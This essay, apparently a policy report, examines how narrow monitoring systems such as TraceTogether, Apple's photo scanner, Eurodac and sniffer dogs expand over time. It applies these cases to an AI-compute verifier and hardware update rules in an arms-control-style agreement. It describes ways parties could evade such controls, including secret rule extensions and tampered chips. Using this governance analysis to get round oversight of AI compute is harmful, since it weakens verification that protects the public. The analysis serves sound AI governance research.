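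In June 2020, Balakrishnan said there was "no intention" to use TraceTogether to catch people breaking existing rules, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. On 4 January 2021, another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), which lets them order anyone to produce data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The police had already used this power in a murder case. The next day, Balakrishnan told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

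This happened without any change to the app, because the power came from a general law outside the programme, much as the order to preserve ChatGPT logs came from outside OpenAI's agreements with its users. Under the Apple-Google design, an officer who seized a phone would have found random numbers without names. If the officer also had a second suspect's phone, an expert might have been able to show that the two suspects had been close together, but could not have listed everyone the first suspect had met.

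The government admitted its error within days and replaced the broken promise with a law. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement published by Singapore's digital ministry, lists seven categories of serious crime for which the police could still use the data, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The new law let the police use more data than the original promise had, but less than the earlier law that conflicted with that promise. The government seems to have kept to the new rule, since MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that the ministry had deleted all the personal tracing data by 1 February 2024, except the data in one murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case somebody challenges the verdict.

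Few people left the programme. In *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, Balakrishnan (2021) told Parliament that by the end of April 4.9 million people had joined, about 92 per cent of everyone over the age of six, and 1,155 had asked to leave. The second figure doesn't include people who stayed registered but stopped carrying their token. Still, the high take-up sits awkwardly with the argument that strict privacy limits win users. Kendall and colleagues found that, even at its peak, only 29 per cent of eligible people in England and Wales had the NHS app's contact tracing switched on. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Singapore offered tokens to all residents.

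The benefit of the additional data is also hard to determine. The Singapore government reported in 2021 that TraceTogether and its other digital tools had cut the average time for tracing contacts from four days to less than one and a half. When a member of parliament later asked for a proper evaluation, the health ministry replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it no longer had detailed data because it had deleted the records. It could give only a total cost of about 180 million Singapore dollars and an estimate of 600,000 quarantine orders issued with the help of TraceTogether and ordinary tracing combined.

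### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, against a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Apple (2021) described the design in a review of how it might fail or be misused. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo that stays the same if someone crops or resizes the picture, and compares it with an encrypted list. The comparison doesn't reveal to the phone whether the photo matches. The phone attaches an encrypted voucher to the photo, and Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only when an account has more than a set number of matches. Human reviewers then look at small copies of those photos and report the account if they confirm that the photos are CSAM.

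Apple planned to set the threshold at 30 matches. In its tests, 3 of 100 million ordinary photos had matched the list by mistake, and for safety Apple assumed a rate of one in a million. If false matches are independent, even a library of five million photos has less than one chance in a trillion of reaching 30. Apple promised that no account's risk would exceed one in a trillion. The calculation covers only accidental matches and doesn't account for someone deliberately making innocent-looking pictures that match the list or adding other pictures to it.

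The second possibility drew the strongest criticism. According to Apple's own review, the matching program cannot recognize child abuse and tests only whether two images are the same. Given a list of banned political cartoons, it would find people who owned them. The digital rights group EFF argued that the plan opened a backdoor to wider surveillance and censorship. The threshold limited the program's answers very well, but the question it tested depended on a list that neither Apple nor its users could read.

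ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that, after the first wave of criticism, Apple made the threshold public and said it would use only images supplied by organisations in more than one country. Apple also said it would publish a fingerprint of the list so that anyone could check that all phones had the same list. These measures would have made it hard for one government to add a picture secretly. But two governments that wanted to find the same cartoon could still have submitted it together, and then only Apple's reviewers, following a rule, would have prevented a report.

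Apple paused its photo-scanning plan after a month and dropped it in December 2022. It explained why in an August 2023 letter, which Pitz reprints in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Apple adopted its critics' argument, asking how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Apple also warned that a system designed for one government could lead others to demand their own versions.

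The system that Apple abandoned would probably have found some people who store abuse images, and victims have since sued the company for failing to look for such images. In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a $32.8 billion claim, ruling that a 1996 law shields Apple from liability (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*). The judge also said that the victims "deserve better" and called on both Apple and lawmakers to act, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. A separate suit by the state of West Virginia is continuing in that state's courts (Douglas, 2026, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*), so Apple still faces pressure to scan several years after it dropped the plan.

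Meanwhile, a milder tool that Apple announced at the same time has spread. It detects nudity in pictures that children send or receive. At first it checked only still images in Apple's Messages app, and only if a parent switched it on. By the time of the 2023 letter, it was on by default for all child accounts, covered video and several other Apple features, and was available to outside developers. Apple had also added a version for adults. The tool checks images on the phone itself, so few people had reason to object to these steps.

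### Eurodac's new users

Under EU rules, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, often the one where the person first entered the EU, so officials need to know whether someone has already registered elsewhere. The EU created the Eurodac database for this purpose with Regulation 2725/2000, and it opened in January 2003. National authorities sent in the fingerprints of asylum seekers aged 14 and over, and the central computer searched for a match. If it found one, it returned the place and date of the earlier claim, the person's sex and a reference number, but no name.

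The Eurodac fingerprint database did not hold names, so there was a technical limit on what anyone could extract from it. Only a rule limited who could search it. The system compares a fingerprint from a burglary in the same way as one from an asylum office, so opening Eurodac to the police required a new law and some new connections but no new kind of search.

Police forces had fingerprints they could not identify, and they wanted access to Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, because searching it would be easier than asking every member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected in 2012 that nobody had shown a sufficient need. The EU adopted the change anyway in Regulation 603/2013, and since July 2015 national police forces and Europol have been able to search the database. They may search it only in specific cases of terrorism or other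 serious crime, and national forces have to check other fingerprint databases first.

Regulation 2024/1358 went much further. It lowered the minimum age to six and added facial images, names, dates of birth, nationalities and copies of identity documents. It also covers more groups of people, including those rescued at sea, and extends storage from 18 months to five years for people who cross the border irregularly. Its official purposes now include controlling irregular migration and returning people to their home countries. By its own terms, the regulation has applied since 12 June 2026, except for the part on people under temporary protection, which applies from June 2029.

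There were reasons for these changes. Without names or links between records, for instance, officials could count asylum claims but could not easily tell how many people had made them. Still, over two decades, a series of public laws let Eurodac answer more questions, give more detailed answers, keep data longer and serve more users. The lack of names had been a technical limit on the database, but it ended when the rule changed, because the governments that ran the database could decide to collect names.

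### A dog that can answer only one question

American courts have considered a single-purpose detector that is an animal, the police sniffer dog. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant or a good reason before they look inside someone's belongings. That protection doesn't apply to a technique that doesn't count as a search.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents took a traveller's luggage at a New York airport and had a dog sniff it for drugs. The Supreme Court ruled that they had held the bags too long, but said that the sniff was not a search. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a dog can sniff a bag without anyone opening it, and that the sniff reveals only whether illegal drugs are present. The Court knew of no other method so limited in both respects.

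*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied this to traffic stops. A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and while the trooper wrote a warning, a second trooper walked a dog around the car. The dog reacted at the trunk, where the troopers found marijuana. Six of the eight justices who took part saw no violation. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband does not intrude on legitimate privacy. He contrasted the dog with a heat sensor that police had pointed at a house in an earlier case, because the sensor could also reveal lawful and intimate activities.

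Justice David Souter's dissent disputed that a dog reveals only contraband, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". Souter cited a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the length of the search. Officers who get a false alert will open an innocent person's trunk and see everything in it. The dog answers only yes or no, but what the owner loses depends on what officers do with that answer. The same is true of a verifier whose false alarms lead inspectors to read honest jobs.

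Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was more concerned with how often police would use the dogs. She warned in her dissent that if a sniff isn't a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't stop police from leading dogs along rows of parked cars, or around cars waiting at a long red light. Justice William Brennan had made a similar argument in *United States v. Jacobsen*, a 1984 case about a chemical test for cocaine. He imagined a device that could detect cocaine inside a building from the street, and argued that the Court's reasoning would let police drive through a neighbourhood and test every home without suspecting anyone.

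In 1998, police in Indianapolis set up six roadblocks, stopped 1,161 vehicles and walked a drug-sniffing dog around each one. They made 104 arrests, 55 of them for drug crimes. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against the roadblocks because they stopped drivers without suspicion, but it did not object to the dogs. Later decisions set further limits. Since 2013, police have needed a warrant or another legal justification to bring a dog to someone's front door, and since 2015 they may not prolong a traffic stop for a sniff without reasonable suspicion. Neither rule limits the sniff itself, so police still face almost no restrictions on using a dog in a public place if it causes no delay.

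### Why narrow checks multiply

Ginsburg and Brennan pointed out that a detector can examine more and more people without becoming any less narrow. Limits on questions and answers do not prevent this kind of growth. People resist intrusive checks, which keeps such checks rare. A check that reveals almost nothing gives people less to resist, so the authorities can carry it out in more places and more often.

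With enough checks, even the number of intrusive searches can rise. Suppose police used to open 1,000 cars a year by hand, and dogs now let them screen 100,000. One car in 100 contains drugs, and the dogs react to 90 per cent of those cars and to 5 per cent of the others. The dogs will give 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones, so about 85 per cent of their alerts will be wrong. Police will open almost 5,000 innocent people's cars, far more than before.

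States A and B could do the same with their verifier. If they replaced the weekly answer with an hourly one, the most it could leak in a year would rise from 82 bits to about 13,800. A yearly cap on leakage would prevent this, but they could still install more verifiers, since each new site would have its own small cap. After a few quiet years, the governments might put one in every university, then in every company with a few AI chips, and point out each time that each verifier releases only one of three answers. The signed file should therefore fix the sites and the number of checks as well as the questions.

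In 2026, a critic objected to a proposal for monitoring AI computing inside enclaves without exposing users' data. The critic thought that people who sincerely want to protect privacy would lose out to agencies that want to watch everyone, as was already happening with systems to keep children off the internet. The critic also argued that private monitoring would make general surveillance easier to introduce because the two are so similar. Another critic rejected the underlying hardware altogether, after decades of watching companies use it to control what customers could do with their own devices.

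The proposal's author had already replied in part, arguing that AI companies could prevent misuse by forcing every request through approved filters, without collecting anyone's conversations, and that outsiders could use attestation to check that nothing except the filters was running. The same method could also show whether a government was using AI for surveillance. Another reader pointed out that people already reveal a great deal to AI companies, whose managers have little to fear except whistleblowers, so a service that provably hides chats from its operator would be an improvement.

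The second reply is convincing for people whose data a company can already read, because a narrow monitor replaces something worse. But the critic was worried about people whom nobody is monitoring yet, and a narrow monitor does not help them. The first reply depends on who can change the filters. Attestation would reveal a new filter, but if the law required that filter, users could only accept it or leave. Apple planned similar protections for its photo list and eventually decided they were not enough.

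### The cases compared

| System | Promised limit | Technical or a rule | Pressure | Outcome | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-Google exposure notification | No names, contacts or locations for health authorities | Names and contacts: technical. Locations: a contract term. | Health officials wanted to find outbreaks. | Both limits held until the shutdown in 2023. Authorities gained anonymous totals. | Tracers could not see where infections happened, and researchers had little data. |
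| TraceTogether | Use for contact tracing only | A rule. The server could identify contacts. | Police were investigating a murder. | Police used the data, and a law then allowed this for seven types of serious crime. | Unknown, because officials deleted the records |
| Apple's photo scanner | Only known abuse images, and only above 30 matches | Threshold: technical. Contents of the list: mostly rules. | Critics feared a wider list. Victims and a US state still want scanning. | Apple withdrew it before launch. | Apple does not find abuse images this way. |
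| Eurodac | Asylum claims only, with no names | Names: technical. Users: a rule. | Police and migration officials wanted more. | The EU let police in from 2015 and enlarged the database in 2024. | Police could not search it, and officials could not easily count people. |
| Drug-sniffing dogs | Only the presence of illegal drugs | Technical, apart from errors | Police wanted to screen people they had no reason to suspect. | The answer stayed the same while courts allowed sniffs without suspicion. | A dog misses other evidence, and its false alerts waste searches. |

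In the two contact-tracing systems, data that nobody had collected stayed out of reach, but a promise alone failed to protect the data that had been collected. A system's owners can later start collecting what it lacked, as Eurodac's did with names. A technical limit seems to last when the people who want more data cannot rebuild the system themselves. Health departments couldn't rewrite the software on every phone, and two large companies were willing to refuse them. The location ban was only a contract term, but it held for the same reason.

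These cases can't show how often narrow systems grow. They are well known because people fought over them, and a single-purpose system that has worked without dispute for thirty years rarely makes the news. Even a random sample of four would be too small. If 47 per cent of all narrow systems eventually grew, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all four in the sample did. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of design. Singapore's government controlled both the app and the police, for example, while the NHS depended on two foreign companies.

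Growth is not always a failure. States expanded nuclear safeguards after 1991 because inspectors with a narrower job had missed Iraq's weapons programme, and some people would also defend letting the police use TraceTogether to solve a murder.

None of the four cases involved rival states examining each other. Either A or B could refuse to expand their verifier, as Apple and Google refused the NHS. If both wanted to expand it, Eurodac would be the closer match, because its member states agreed to expand the database and the asylum seekers whose fingerprints were in it had no part in that agreement.

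## Rules for changing the verifier's job

If states A and B both want their verifier to do more, no design can stop them permanently. But their agreement can determine how many parties must consent to a change, how long the change takes and who finds out about it.

### Five ways to hold the limits in place

The table lists five kinds of lock on a verifier's job, from weakest to strongest.

| Lock | Who can defeat it | How that would show |
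|---|---|---|
| A written promise | Whoever runs the machine, or a government with a more general law | Perhaps not until somebody asks, as with TraceTogether |
| A published change log | An operator who leaves out a change, or parties who make one openly | The attested fingerprint would match no entry in the log. An open change appears in the log, if anyone reads it. |
| Signatures from every party | All the parties together, or a thief who has their keys | The parties see each signed version. The public sees it only if they publish it. |
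| An expiry date | Parties who renew out of habit, or an owner who tampers with the clock | Each renewal leaves new signatures. A slowed clock would disagree with other clocks. |
| Hardware that cannot do more | Someone who opens or replaces the machine | Broken seals, or parts that don't match the published design |

A change log makes it harder to alter the verifier in secret. A and B could publish the questions and fingerprint of each version, and link the entries in a hash chain so that nobody can rewrite an old one. But if the log gains forty small entries a year, people will stop reading it.

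Signatures let either state refuse a change. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a module that enforces rules on AI systems. The module loads new rules only if a valid signature matches their hash, so whoever delivers the file doesn't need to be trusted. It can also require signatures from any M of N authorised people.

An added question normally stays until someone gathers the support to remove it, but one with an expiry date disappears unless someone gathers the support to keep it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building expiry into AI chips with thousands of tiny circuits, each of which blocks essential logic unless it has a recent authorisation. Each circuit issues a random number, and an outside authority returns a licence that is valid only for that number and adds to the circuit's usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An owner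 would have to disable thousands of circuits spread across the chip to escape the limit.

Fixed hardware is the strongest safeguard against changes, but it can cover only part of an AI verifier. States A and B could build an output gate that can produce only three signals. Even with both states' signatures, nobody could get a paragraph of explanation through it. But the gate would not stop them from giving the language model behind it a new question. Cankaya, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) favour flexible hardware in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, but they acknowledge that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

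### Update rules for flexible AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed published rules for changing a verifier's job. It proposes deliberately flexible hardware, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that sees all data and instructions passing in or out. This processor could confirm claims about the chip's work, such as how much computation went into training a model, and could also block work that breaks a set of rules. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys and might destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set the rules.

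These devices don't exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that metering computation on the chip still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. But the update rules require only a device that can check signatures, so A and B could apply them to a verifier much sooner.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for accepting updates. It hashes the proposed software and checks the signatures, skipping any from unauthorised parties or from parties it has already counted. It accepts the update once it finds valid signatures from *k* of the *n* authorised parties. The threshold can vary, with a supermajority required to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a number within an agreed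 range. A and B might treat the weekly sample size as such a number.

An update can also change *k* or the list of signers. Suppose five states hold keys and any four can approve a change. Those four could lower the threshold to three or remove the fifth state, and later changes would need less agreement than the original treaty required. Changing *k* or the list of signers should therefore require every signature, even if other changes need fewer.

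A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), recommends a basic arrangement for treaties:

1. Every approver, probably a major state or bloc, has to sign each change to the rules.
2. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chips then lock.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

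Unanimity prevents one group from writing rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Expiry forces every owner to install the latest version, but without the third rule, one approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism would have a strong reason to refuse.

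Extensions make fraud possible. After the approvers agree on stricter rules, a few of them might secretly extend the old version and keep using it in their own data centres. The report suggests that chips attest which version they are running and be unable to return to an earlier one. The approvers' signing devices could also number each signature, so that nobody could approve two conflicting versions for the same period. Even so, a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and then run those chips on the old rules.

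The report also considers ordinary voting. If a change needed six of nine votes, a state would need four votes to block it alone. According to the report, major states would probably insist on having enough votes to do this, because the others could otherwise pass a rule that slows down a chip or model used mainly by one country. Smaller states could share a veto by acting as one approver.

A and B can't copy the expiry rule directly. An AI chip's owner wants to renew expired software to regain the use of the chip, but a state that is cheating wouldn't want to renew an expired verifier, because the expiry lets it escape inspection. The expiry date should therefore apply only to added questions. The original three questions would stay in force as long as the agreement does, and each added question would lapse after perhaps two years unless both states signed it again.

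This resembles the report's "baseline ruleset", a permanent set of permissions that a chip could return to when its current rules expire. The report compares it to a bill of rights. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a fallback version can't be changed, nobody can fix its security flaws without the users' cooperation. A and B should therefore make the original questions permanent but allow repairs to the software that answers them.

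Another option in the report is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive for the chips' users. For a verifier, this could mean that both states must sign to add a question, but either can remove an added question alone. A cheating state would remove a question just before the answer exposed the cheating, so a removal should apply only to records created at least six months after it.

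### How long the original limits might last

Suppose that, each year, an attempt to expand the verifier's job succeeds with a probability of 5 per cent. The chance that the original limits last 20 years is

(1 − 0.05)<sup>20</sup> = 0.36

or 36 per cent. The chance falls below one half after about 13 and a half years. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this rate, but it shows how a small annual risk adds up.

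Suppose a second party must also approve every expansion, and it too would approve one in 5 per cent of years. If the two parties decide independently, both approve in only 0.25 per cent of years (0.05 × 0.05), and the original limits have a 95 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

They won't be independent if the same event frightens both parties. Suppose that in 2 per cent of years there is an emergency, such as a major AI-assisted attack, in which every party with a veto approves the expansion. To keep each party's overall rate at 5 per cent, let each approve independently in 3.06 per cent of the other years. The chance that two parties both approve in a given year is then

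0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209

or about 2.1 per cent, more than eight times the independent figure.

| Parties with a veto | Chance that the limits last 20 years, if decisions are independent | The same chance with shared emergencies |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 95% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 67% |

When emergencies are shared, a third veto adds almost nothing, and even a hundred vetoes could not raise the chance above 67 per cent. A and B would gain more by choosing a veto-holder that reacts differently in a crisis. A close ally of both governments would probably panic when they did. A third country with no data centres under inspection might react differently, as might a court that has to hear from the people whose records the verifier reads.

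Expiry dates help too. If every emergency expansion lapsed after 90 days unless the parties made it permanent, and they did so for only one in five, then with two vetoes the chance of a lasting expansion would fall to about 0.5 per cent a year. The original limits would then have a 91 per cent chance of surviving 20 years. This depends on the parties letting the other four in five lapse, which is difficult when no politician wants to be blamed for the next attack.

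### What inspectors missed in Iraq

A high chance of keeping a verifier's original limits is valuable only if those limits were right. Iraq, for example, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, which in practice concentrated on the nuclear material it had declared. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre, checked that material and reported nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

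A and B's verifier could fail in the same way, because it reads only the logs of declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden computing is the part of an AI agreement that will fail first. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing, a violation will fit in an ordinary-looking building. The verifier could then report every week, accurately, that the declared sites were compliant, yet do almost nothing to serve the agreement's purpose.

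In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. According to NTI (2021), a nuclear security nonprofit, a state that adopts it tells the IAEA about research on the nuclear fuel cycle and about the manufacture and export of sensitive technology. The state also lets the agency verify this information and gives inspectors visas for repeated visits. Inspectors can visit undeclared sites at short notice.

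Each state decides for itself whether to accept these wider powers. A draft from an NPT review conference, quoted by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, calls this a "sovereign decision" but says that a protocol is a legal obligation once it is in force. Progress has been slow. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Australia's protocol entered into force in December 1997, while Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had protocols in force, two more than a year earlier, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

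Asking for consent lets the states that worry others most refuse or change their minds. Iran agreed to apply the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a planned agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia omits the protocol. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, so they would not find a secret plant elsewhere in the country.

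### Amendment and creep

The IAEA's reforms after Iraq are a good example of an open amendment. The agency separated the measures that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors had access, from those that needed new legal authority. It set out the new powers in the Additional Protocol before anyone used them. The states whose sites would be opened had to agree, and any that declined kept their old agreements.

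Creep lacks at least one of these features. Singapore's police used TraceTogether data before most users knew that the police could. The EU expanded Eurodac through published laws, but the asylum seekers in the database had no say. If A and B agreed to search their logs for dissidents, both governments would have consented without deceiving each other, but the people in the logs would still have good reason to call it creep. Publishing each proposed question and requiring both parliaments to vote on it would give those people some chance to object, at least in countries where parliaments are independent.

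States can also be pressured to consent. A statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes safeguards agreements and additional protocols as the current verification standard under the NPT, and encourages all IAEA members to promote them everywhere. A small country that needs nuclear fuel or foreign investment may find it hard to refuse them, though they still require its signature.

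Some changes are hard to classify because they alter how a verifier works without altering its formal powers. The IAEA recently revised how it plans inspections for individual states. It says the new procedure changes neither side's rights or obligations, and that the expected number of inspections and similar activities stayed the same or fell for almost all of those states. But a few could expect more. A and B would face the same problem when they replaced the verifier's language model. They could run both models on 10,000 trial jobs and treat the replacement as a full amendment if more than an agreed number of verdicts differed.

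An amendment can favour the inspectors even if everyone consents to it. In 2026, participants in an AI safety hackathon coded 128 past arms-control agreements for the power to inspect, the burden of compliance and the power to contest a finding. Agreements that gave more power to inspect also tended to impose a heavier burden, but the power to contest did not increase as much. Two-party agreements tended to have strong inspections and heavy obligations, while agreements with more parties offered more consultation and weaker inspections.

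This was a short project, and its coding records whether a right exists on paper, not who benefits from it. One participant points out that the NPT looks mild in the data even though it places most of the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons. The finding still suggests that, as a rule, A and B should not let a new question take effect until they have agreed what evidence would clear a job it flags.

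They may also need someone else to judge disputes. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. But across all the agreements, international bodies carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, in which one party questions another's compliance. Thirteen cases are too few to show that outside bodies handle disputes better, but they suggest that states often prefer an outside body when relations are tense. An outside body that already ruled on appeals could also hold the additional veto over expansions.

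### Ways around any lock

Locks on the verifier don't stop the parties from building another one. A and B could leave the original machine untouched and put a second beside it that reads customers' conversations and writes long reports. The agreement could forbid any other machine from receiving the records, but the two governments could sign a new agreement. A could also build a wider system alone, since it already controls its own data centres. But a second machine needs a budget, a room and people to run it, so it is easier to notice than a new question added to the original verifier's list.

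The parties can also act more harshly on the verifier's answers while keeping those answers narrow. For example, "not compliant" might lead to an inquiry in the first year and to sanctions in the fifth, even though the verifier's fingerprint hasn't changed. A and B can put the consequences in the signed file and protect them with the same vetoes as the questions, but neither can control what the other's army does.

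A state has less reason to let inspectors in if it expects bombing to follow an unfavourable finding. On 12 June 2025, for example, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Solomon (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, welcomed the resolution on behalf of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June, according to the IAEA (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the finding caused the attacks.

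Finally, a party can leave or stop cooperating. On 25 June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that a national law could not create obligations for the agency and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). This did not restore access, and in September 2026 Grossi said that inspectors had done no verification work in Iran for more than six months, except for one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*).

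A verifier that can't adapt gives even an honest state a reason to leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has a simple model of that decision, in which two states can either keep an agreement or race to build more powerful AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth U, and losing it is worth nothing. If the race ends in a catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise the first state to break the agreement wins with probability *w*, breaking it pays when

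U × (1 − *d*) × *w* > 1

With U at 1.5 and *d* at 10 per cent, a state would need more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If the verifier became so outdated that keeping the agreement was worth only 0.8, a 60 per cent chance would be enough.

The numbers are guesses, but they show that limits on expanding the verifier's job can be too strict. If A and B make expansion almost impossible and hidden data centres become common, they may end up with no verifier. They could reduce this risk by scheduling a review every five years, as the NPT does, and requiring six months' notice before either state withdraws. The verifier would keep running during those six months, so a state couldn't leave just before a check it expected to fail.
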